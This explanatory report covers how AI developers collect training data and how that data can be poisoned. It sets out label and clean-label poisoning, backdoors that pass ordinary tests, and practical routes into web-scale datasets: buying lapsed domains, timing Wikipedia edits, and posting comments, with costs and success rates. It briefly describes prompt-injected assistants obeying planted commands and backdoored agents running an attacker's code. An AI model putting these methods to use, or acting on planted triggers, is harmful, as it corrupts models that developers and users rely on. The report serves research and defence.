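# Data poisoning, privacy leakage and data quality in the training data of deployed AI systems

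## How deployed AI systems collect and reuse training data

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT learns from a large part of the public web, answers written by paid staff, and earlier conversations with users. The companies behind these assistants gather most of this material automatically, from people they do not know, and in quantities too large for anyone to read. After each release, they collect new data, some of it from the model's users, and train the next version on the old and new data together.

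This arrangement creates three risks. Outsiders may be able to change the model by deliberately adding or altering training examples, which is called *data poisoning*. The model may also reveal private information, because training data contains names, addresses and private conversations, and a model can retain some of it closely enough for a stranger to extract it. Finally, the developer may not be able to tell what the data contains, because software did nearly all of the selecting. In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) already listed protecting adaptive systems, which keep learning after release, against poisoned data among the field's open research directions.

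### A spam filter

SpamBayes, an email filter from 2004, is simple enough to follow by hand. It counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and it combines the counts into a score, treating each word as separate evidence. (Statisticians call this a naive Bayes classifier.)

A filter of this kind collects whatever arrives in the inbox, though its maker may have it skip duplicates and unreadable messages. The user labels messages by marking them as spam, and one email together with its label makes one *training example*. Training consists of counting how many spam and legitimate messages contain each word. Suppose the filter has counted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the spam messages and 200 of the legitimate ones. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely beforehand, a message containing that word is spam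 with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. To test the filter, its maker runs it on labelled mail left out of the counts and checks how much spam gets through and how many legitimate messages it blocks. After release, the filter updates its counts as the user marks more messages, which is a simple form of retraining.

If 100 spam messages then arrive, each containing "invoice", and the user correctly marks them all as spam, the word will have appeared in 120 of 1,100 spam messages, and the same calculation gives about 35%. The filter is now closer to blocking real invoices, even though every label is correct. Nelson and colleagues published this attack on SpamBayes in 2008, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes it. An attacker can copy the vocabulary from a sample of the victim's legitimate mail or, without a sample, use a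 dictionary of likely words.

### A chat assistant

The stages are the same for a chat assistant, but there is too much data to check by hand. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of text. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read it all. The training data also included more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio.

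According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, automatic filters first remove spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that compile personal information, and the company also removes duplicates. The remaining data is used for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining on text needs no human labels because the model has to predict each token from the ones before it, and the text already contains the correct token.

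OpenAI's example is the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The *loss* measures how far off it was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{next token})$$

If the text continues with "right" and the model had given that word 10%, the loss is 2.30. At 50% it is 0.69. A large model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, and the gradient is a list showing, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A *gradient step* moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

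$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{gradient}$$

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step in training. Developers average the gradient over a batch of many examples, take a step, and go on to the next batch. The calculation does not depend on whether a sentence is true, who wrote it, or whether its author wanted it public.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, both stress that a model does not store its training text like a database. This is a fair description of the weights, but a model may still reproduce particular passages, and OpenAI gives that risk as a reason for removing duplicates from training data.

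Pretraining produces a model that continues text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, using data that people or other models have prepared more deliberately. In Anthropic's account, the model generates several answers to a prompt, human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and further training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The model also learns to imitate good answers paired with prompts. Before release, Anthropic tests the model on fixed sets of questions and tries to make it misbehave.

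New data can reach a released model within weeks. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the EU market on 3 September 2026, with some of its data collected as late as 6 August. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists July 2026 as the date of both the newest data and the release. Older data also stays in use. OpenAI's crawled data goes back to about March 2013, and Anthropic reserves the right to reuse its training material for newer versions. Meta adds data to its AI products on a "rolling, ongoing basis". These statements show that companies continually collect and reuse data, but not how often they change the weights of a model already in service rather than build a successor.

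### Sources of data, and who can alter them

Outsiders have two ways in, as Goldblum and colleagues point out. They can place material on the web and wait for a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, or they can send it directly to a system that collects from its users. Large assistants are open to both. OpenAI and Anthropic report much the same mixture of sources:

| Source | Examples | Who can alter it before training |
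|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | The companies' own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot; Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment, and whoever controls a site |
| Public datasets | Collections on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and data | The uploader, later contributors, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Licensed and private datasets | Publishers' archives, data brokers' files | The supplier, its staff, and the people it collected from |
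| Contractors and professionals | Written answers, ratings, samples of office work | The worker and the firm that employs them |
| User conversations and ratings | Chats, coding sessions, thumbs up or down | Any account holder, and authors of text that users bring into a chat |
| Model-written text | Practice questions, translations, sample answers | The developer; indirectly, anyone who influenced the model that wrote it |

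The sources in the last two rows are less closed than they appear. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* includes uploaded files and information from websites visited with Gemini, Google's assistant, in the saved activity that the company uses for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but not what a user copies from them into the conversation. An outsider's document can therefore enter training data through a user who didn't intend to pass it on. As for model-written text, OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the data for GPT-6 Astra, so a fault in one of the earlier models could in principle carry over to GPT-6 Astra.

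Outside researchers can check little of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, which would identify the set of pages, and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. By December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently lacked one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both received a D+ for usefulness. The grades measure disclosure, and a developer may know much more about its data than it publishes.

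### Which services train on conversations by default

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI use individuals' conversations for training unless the user takes steps to prevent it, and Claude's contract works the same way. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, sharing is on by default until the user switches it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*

Google trains generative models on activity saved through Gemini's Keep Activity setting, which is on by default for users aged 18 or over. Human reviewers also read some of the chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' replies. By default, Google trains on the transcripts of spoken conversations but not on the audio recordings, video or shared screens.

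Anthropic describes its default for training on conversations in two ways. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) permits training "unless you opt out", while its notice on model training refers to users who have "opted into" it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the opt-out terms as a reversal of the earlier rule, under which users had to enable training themselves. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users select a preference when they sign up, and existing users had to select one to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. But the rule is still opt-out, because the contract allows training for anyone who has not switched it off.

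Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on conversations with its assistant. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Europe and Brazil could refuse. Meta began training on European users' public posts and chatbot conversations on 27 May 2025, according to the plan Fortune (2025) described, which gave users the right to opt out and excluded private WhatsApp messages.

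Business customers' data, unlike consumers', is excluded from training by default. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API (the interface through which other software calls its models) unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services.

Opting out does not keep all of a user's data out of training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that rating a response with a thumbs up or down makes the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic has a similar rule, and Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback.

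These defaults matter more for privacy than for poisoning. An opt-out setting protects people who find it and use it, but an attacker wants to be in the training data and will leave training switched on, or use the rating button to submit a chosen conversation. The attacker still cannot count on any particular chat being used, because the companies say only that they *may* train on these conversations, and they filter them first.

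### A false web page before and after training

Suppose someone publishes a web page falsely stating that a bicycle helmet failed its safety test. When a user asks an assistant about the helmet, the assistant searches the web, fetches the page, adds its text to the model's context, and repeats the false claim. The model's weights have not changed, so this source of the error is removed if the page disappears or the user turns off web search.

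Several attacks happen while the model is in use. In a *prompt injection*, the page also contains text written as a command to the assistant, such as to recommend a rival helmet, and the assistant obeys it. Many organisations give their assistant a private collection of documents to search, called a *retrieval store*. Someone who slips the false page into this collection has poisoned it, and the assistant will retrieve the page for anyone who asks a matching question until an administrator deletes it. In an *evasion attack* on the spam filter, a spammer words a message so that the existing filter lets it through. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish evasion from poisoning because evasion does not change the training data.

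Some months later, a crawler copies the same page. The text passes the filters because it is fluent and not spam, and the developer trains a new model on it. Training makes the model slightly more likely to produce the false sentence. One page among trillions of tokens may have no visible effect, but with enough copies, the new model can repeat the claim with web search off and long after the page has gone. The claim may also enter the training data a second time, through the saved conversation in which the first user received the wrong answer.

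Whether the page counts as data poisoning depends on why its author wrote it. It is poisoning if the author wanted to change what future models say about the helmet, but not if the author misread a test report or wanted only to mislead shoppers. The same text has the same effect on the model's weights in all three cases, and a data filter can't distinguish them because it has access only to the text. Backdoor attacks involve both training and use, since the attacker plants examples before training and then needs a particular input, the trigger, when the model is in use.

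An operator who notices the false claim can narrow down its source by repeating the question in an empty conversation, with web search and document stores disconnected. If the claim appears again, it comes from the model itself. This does not prove that anyone planted it, or even that the page was in the training data, because language models also produce false statements that appear in no document.

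## What data poisoning does to a model

If the false helmet page was poisoning, its author wanted future models to repeat one claim. Other attackers want a model that fails at everything, or one that fails only when they give a signal. Attackers may be able to achieve the same aim by changing labels, by altering the examples themselves, or by less direct means.

### What attackers want

An attacker who wants *general degradation* tries to make the model perform worse in general. In a 2012 attack cited by Goldblum and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues computed training points that lowered the overall accuracy of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Goldblum and colleagues also describe a defensive use, in which a social media company slightly alters every image it publishes so that a competitor who copies the images and trains a model on them gets a useless one.

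A *targeted error* affects particular inputs. The Venomave attack, for example, changes how a speech recognition system classifies one person's pronunciation of one digit. Recommender systems suggest products based on past ratings, so an attacker can rate products from fake accounts to make real customers see a chosen item more often.

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that stays inactive until someone presents a trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea in deep networks to a 2017 experiment in which researchers digitally added stickers to some training pictures of stop signs and mislabelled those pictures. A classifier with such a backdoor reads a plain stop sign correctly but misreads one with the sticker. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing style, according to *Evolving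 Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The planted behaviour can also be an action. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and Loughridge, 2026) studies backdoors in agents, including one that runs an attacker's code.

### What attackers change

The simplest poisoning method is to change labels. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried this on image generators, where the caption serves as the label. To attack the concept "dog", they attached captions about dogs to pictures of cats. They repeated this for 121 concepts on a model trained from scratch on a million captioned images. Human raters judged that the model drew the wrong thing 82% of the time with 500 mismatched pairs and 98% of the time with 1,000.

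Five hundred poisoned pairs in a million is a poisoning rate of only 0.05%. But even a large dataset can contain little about any one subject. An average of only 2,260 clean images were related to the concept under attack, so the poisoned pairs made up about 18% of the relevant examples.

Anyone who compares the picture with the caption will notice a cat labelled as a dog. Nightshade, the tool that Shan and colleagues went on to build, avoids this by keeping the label correct and altering the image. It starts from a real photograph of a dog, $x$, and a typical picture of a cat, $x^a$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that solves

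$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^{a})\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le p$$

Here $F$ is the model's feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content, and $p$ is the largest change allowed. The altered image still looks like a dog to a person, but its numbers resemble those of a cat, and the model learns to associate them with the word "dog". About 100 such images were enough on all four generators tested. They work better than mislabelled pictures partly because their gradients all point in one direction, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their gradients partly cancel out.

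Both methods still put the unwanted association into the data. *Indirect* poisoning leaves it out. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, made language models learn secrets that appeared nowhere in their training text. Each secret consisted of a prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response. Using a model they had already trained, the researchers computed the gradient that would teach it the secret, $\nabla L^{(s)}$. They then searched for other sequences of tokens whose own gradient, $\nabla L^{(p)}$, pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the two:

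$$\cos\left(\nabla L^{(s)},\ \nabla L^{(p)}\right)$$

A gradient step on one of these sequences has roughly the same effect as a step on the secret itself. The researchers scattered the sequences through the training data of a new model that started from different random weights.

Their largest model had 1.4 billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005%, or under 500,000, were poison. Given four secret prompts, it ranked the correct response tokens among its most likely continuations so often that a model without the poison would match it by chance with a probability of about $10^{-55}$. (With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token lands in a model's top 20 only 0.04% of the time.)

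This method has a clear weakness as an attack, because the poison reads as a jumble of words and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. It also assumes the attacker knows how the victim's model splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method for dataset owners who want to find out whether someone has trained on their data. Writing the secret directly into the data implants it more reliably, but a developer can block a model from repeating its training text word for word.

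### Poisoning as two nested problems

All of these attackers face the same mathematical problem. The learner picks the weights that minimise the loss on the data it receives, and the attacker picks part of the data with that in mind:

$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} \ A\big(\theta^*(X_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, X_c \cup X_p} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

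$X_c$ is the clean data, $X_p$ is the poison, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on the mixture of the two. The attacker solves the outer problem, whose loss $A$ is low when the trained model misbehaves as planned. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the poison the attacker can use without being detected, such as images that look normal.

In a toy spam filter, each message has a score $x$, which is higher the more suspicious its words are. The filter fits a line $f(x) = wx + b$ to labels of +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail by minimising the average squared error, and it blocks a message if $f(x)$ is above zero. The clean data has nine legitimate messages at $x = -2$ and nine spam messages at $x = 2$. The best line is $f(x) = 0.5x$, so the filter blocks messages with scores above zero.

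A spammer wants a message with a score of 0.4 to get through, and controls an account that can mark messages as legitimate. The learner responds to different choices of poison as follows:

| Poison, all marked legitimate | Fitted line | Boundary | Message at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500x | 0 | Blocked |
| One message at x = 2 | 0.450x − 0.100 | 0.22 | Blocked |
| Two messages at x = 2 | 0.409x − 0.182 | 0.44 | Gets through |
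| One message at x = 6 | 0.286x − 0.143 | 0.50 | Gets through |

One extreme message moves the boundary further than two typical ones, because squared error weights large misses heavily. The extreme message is also easier to spot, so a careful spammer may prefer the two typical ones. In every row, the filter still classifies all 18 original messages correctly.

The attacker cannot solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, because every candidate set of poison would need its own training run. Goldblum and colleagues describe two shortcuts. The attacker can simulate a few training steps and work backwards through them, or match gradients, as in Winter Soldier.

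### How far a little poison moves the weights

For small amounts of poison there is a general formula, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, take as their starting point. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning rate, $L_P$ the average loss on clean data and $L_Q$ the average loss on poison. The learner minimises the mixture

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_P(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L_Q(\theta)$$

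Call the best weights on clean data $\theta_0$ and the best weights on the mixture $\theta_\varepsilon$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\nabla L_P(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L_Q(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, $\theta_\varepsilon$ lies close to $\theta_0$. The clean gradient is zero at $\theta_0$ and grows in proportion to the distance from it, so $\nabla L_P(\theta_\varepsilon) \approx H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0)$. Substituting this and dropping terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ gives

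$$H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0) + \varepsilon g \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

The vector $g = \nabla L_Q(\theta_0) - \nabla L_P(\theta_0)$ measures the strength and direction of the poison's effect on the clean weights, and its second term is zero at the clean optimum. The formula for the weight shift has a minus sign because training moves against the gradient. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves around $\theta_0$. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the clean data constrains the weights only weakly and $H^{-1}$ is large, so the same $g$ moves the weights much further than it would where the loss curves sharply.

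In the toy filter, two of the 20 messages are poisoned, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $g = (4, 2)$, so $H^{-1}g = (1, 2)$. The formula predicts that $w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and $b$ from 0 to −0.2. The exact values in the table are 0.409 and −0.182.

The same reasoning gives the damage to the model's performance on clean data. Let $R$ be the loss on clean test data and $G$ its Hessian. If $\theta_0$ is also the lowest point of $R$, there is no slope there, and a small move costs only

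$$R(\theta_\varepsilon) - R(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

For the toy filter, this comes to $4\varepsilon^2$, or 0.04 at a poisoning rate of 10% and 0.01 at 5%. Halving the poisoning rate cuts the damage to a quarter, and very low rates do almost no damage.

### Language models do not follow the square law

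Halder and colleagues tested this by pretraining language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with poison. The poison consisted of chats in which the assistant answered in random characters or switched to French. They compared each model with a clean one of the same size, data budget and training schedule, and measured the relative increase in *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, on clean text. The increase followed a power law,

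$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

but the exponent $a$ was not a whole number. It also changed during training and, by the end of the planned run, was higher for larger models, as was $C$.

This is odd, because Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth model at a proper minimum can only produce whole-number powers of the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, normally the square. (By "smooth" they mean analytic, so that a power series describes the loss exactly near the minimum.) Stopping training early adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is still a whole-number power. Over a limited range of poisoning rates, a sum of $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$ terms can look much like a single power between 1 and 2, so the fitted curves alone do not rule out a smooth model.

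The explanation they propose is *heavy-tailed* data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose that examples larger than $u$ occur with a probability of about $u^{-q}$, so that a small $q$ means a heavy tail, and that the learner limits the influence of any one example to a level $\tau$. The limit throws away information from the extreme clean examples, which causes an error of about $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. Poison can pull with the full strength allowed, which causes an error of about $\varepsilon\tau$. Raising $\tau$ reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance at $\tau \approx \varepsilon^{-1/q}$, where both are about $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$. The loss grows as the square of the error:

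$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon^{\,2-2/q}$$

The exponent is 1.5 when $q = 4$ and 1 when $q = 2$. It returns to 2 as the tail gets thinner.

This calculation assumes plenty of data for each of the model's parameters. When clean examples are scarce, one poisoned example can dominate a parameter, and the exponent becomes $q/(q+2)$. For $q = 2$ the exponent is 0.5, so halving the poison removes less than a third of the damage.

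Both exponents are proved for a simplified regression model in which each example affects a single coordinate, and simulations agree with them. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time acts like $\tau$ in language models, because a model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and training stops before that learning is complete. This requires inverse curvature to have a heavy-tailed distribution, which their measurements from a model with about 168 million weights support. They also assume that training stops near the point where the two errors balance. Their poisoning rates were higher than those in studies of backdoors, and they warn that the power law may not hold at very small rates.

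### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Performance on clean data is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor, because a backdoor can leave that performance unchanged. Suppose the toy filter has a second input, $z$, which is 1 if a message contains a rare marker and 0 otherwise. No clean message contains the marker. The attacker adds one message with $x = 2$ and $z = 1$, labeled legitimate, and the learner fits $f = wx + vz + b$. It can fit every example perfectly with $w = 0.5$, $v = -2$ and $b = 0$. The filter still scores messages without the marker exactly as it did before the attack, but a typical spam message that contains the marker scores −1 instead of +1 and gets through.

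The formula for the shift in the weights does not apply here. The loss on clean examples does not depend on $v$, so $H$ has no inverse. For the same reason, the clean data does not limit how far an attacker can shift $v$, and a clean test set cannot reveal the change.

In a real network, the trigger and ordinary inputs share weights, so the separation is less perfect, though it can still be very good. In Winter Soldier, the poisoned 1.4-billion-weight model with five-token secrets scored 63.9% on a set of easy science questions, against 64.4% for a clean model, and 69.5% against 69.8% on everyday physical reasoning. Both models were close to guessing on MMLU, a harder multiple-choice test, so their similar scores on it mean little. The poisoned model gave the secret response to the secret prompt, but not to ordinary text or other random tokens.

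Fendley and colleagues therefore measure attack success rate separately from performance on clean data. A tester who does not know the trigger can measure only performance on clean data. If a trigger occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 such prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Finding a backdoor requires more than checking for wrong answers on normal inputs, and a later section covers methods for doing so.

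### Artists who alter their own pictures

Nightshade is meant for artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work. Its makers also offer Glaze, which makes it harder to fine-tune a model to copy one artist's style. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

Using Nightshade is data poisoning under this report's definition, because the artist alters a likely training example to change what a model learns from it. In a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the tool's makers said their goal was to raise the cost of unlicensed data until paying artists became a realistic alternative, not to break models. But this deterrent works only because training on the pictures would damage the model. Using Glaze also counts, and Shan and colleagues themselves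 describe it as a use of data poisoning. Taking pictures down also affects future models, but it isn't data poisoning because the artist doesn't add or alter any data.

Calling something data poisoning does not imply that the poisoner is in the wrong. An artist has no duty to supply usable training data to a company that ignores requests not to copy the artist's work. Poisoning can still harm other people, since a damaged model is worse for everyone who uses it. Poisoning the concept "dog" also spoils pictures of puppies and huskies. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 images for each, the model produced worse images even for unrelated prompts. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, which is worse than the 35.5 of a generator from 2017.

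It is doubtful whether the tools still protect anyone. Shan and colleagues argued that artists would benefit even if developers learned to detect Nightshade, because developers who discarded the altered pictures would no longer be training on them. But the system described in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and it also removed the alteration, so developers could train on the pictures again.

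Simpler methods also work. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that Glaze 2.0 protected pictures no better than the previous version against copyists who first cleaned the pictures with an AI upscaler. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) showed that ordinary image-editing models can strip many kinds of protection when given a simple text prompt. The University of Chicago's *Glaze* site lists a later version changed to resist a new attack, but an update cannot protect copies of a picture that scrapers already have.

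## How attackers get contaminated samples into web-scale datasets

Artists who post altered pictures depend on a scraper copying them and no filter removing them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two more reliable ways for an attacker to get contaminated samples into a particular dataset. Both exploited how people published and copied datasets at the time.

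### Replacing the pictures behind an old list

Many of the large image datasets of the early 2020s were lists of web addresses where the images could be found. LAION-400M, for example, had about 400 million addresses, each with a caption copied from the page where the picture appeared. Copyright, privacy and storage costs discouraged maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Anyone training on one of these datasets ran a program that downloaded each picture from its address, sometimes years after the maintainers had made the list. Most lists included no way to check whether a picture had changed since then.

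If the holder of a web domain stops paying to renew it, someone else can buy the domain and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the dataset's maintainer and a later downloader see different content at the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, a similar list. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. (Their updated table, for 2023, gives a lower range of 0.01% to 0.61%.) Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but some of COYO-700M's domains had already lapsed on the day of its release because the list had taken nearly a year to compile.

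The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, so the attacker has to find addresses whose captions already contain a useful word. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

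An attack on an old list of URLs works only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, served only an error message from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method. They found none in LAION-400M, and the one suspicious domain in the other dataset belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

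Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a *cryptographic hash* with each address, a short string computed from the file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. The download program computes the hash of whatever it receives and discards the picture if it doesn't match the published one. Six of the ten datasets adopted this defence: four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions collections, CC3M and CC12M. They also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

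Checking images against their hashes stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has recompressed. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. A developer who required a match would lose more than 60% of the surviving images. A hash that ignored small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design replacement images that still match. The loss of usable images may help explain why three datasets released after the warning came without hashes.

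### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on complete snapshots that Wikipedia publishes instead of letting crawlers copy its live site. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the snapshot program copies the page.

The program that made Wikipedia's snapshots went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published its progress. Carlini and colleagues could use the previous snapshot to predict when the program would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. If an attacker edited the article shortly before then, the edit would stay in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor removed it from the live site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues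 call this attack *frontrunning poisoning*.

The attacker has to edit an article shortly before the program copies it, because someone may undo an earlier edit and a later one will miss the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues combined their prediction errors with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undid changes, and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would reach the English snapshot. For other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%, partly because a small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for timing errors. Carlini and colleagues describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but they concede that account blocks and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from attacking every article. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds, since an attacker interested in one article can try again at the next snapshot.

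Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to how Wikimedia makes its snapshots. One was to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, it would miss about $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of false edits made at random times. The other was to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimate that editors undo only half of bad edits within five minutes but 90% within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

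Neither these changes nor hashes would protect a general web crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct it.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could poison data from the rest of the web by posting comments under other people's articles. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones of about 38 words, then ran the pages through the software that cleans web text for Dolma 3.

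The table applies their survival rates to an attacker who tries 190,000 pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives when software extracts the text from the page | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the test for English | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

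The last three rows together let through 5.5% of the extracted comments. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training data is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues take as their target 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues (2025) found sufficient to plant a backdoor. Reaching it would take 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

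That number overstates the work involved, because most of the attempts end at a page with no comments. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. But the 3.4% includes sites that require an account, and only about 23% of the pages with comments accept posts without one. An attacker who avoided creating accounts would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough places to post, assuming that comments there survive at the same rate, though commenting software can work on this scale.

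The filters do little to stop poisoned comments because they assess whole pages, so a false comment under a well-written article passes along with the article. One simulated comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia got through the quality classifier. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, not far above the 5.5% for poisoned pages. The page matters more than the wording of the comment. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, survival did not improve significantly.

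The attacker's wording matters more if the developer has a language model rewrite web text before training, as some do to improve its quality. In a test of this step, false claims in ordinary prose survived in 65% of documents, a trigger string in 7% and random characters in about 1%. A backdoor planted through comments could therefore lose its trigger. Plain false claims would usually get through, but the target of 250 documents comes from experiments with backdoors and may not be right for such claims.

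Advertisements fail as a way to get text into these datasets, although anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites at once, because their text is not in the page that a crawler saves. Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, without running its scripts, and most advertising slots are empty until a script has run an auction to fill them. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but about three quarters of all slots held an embedded frame, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. The few slots with readable text contained only Google's own topic suggestions or stray code.

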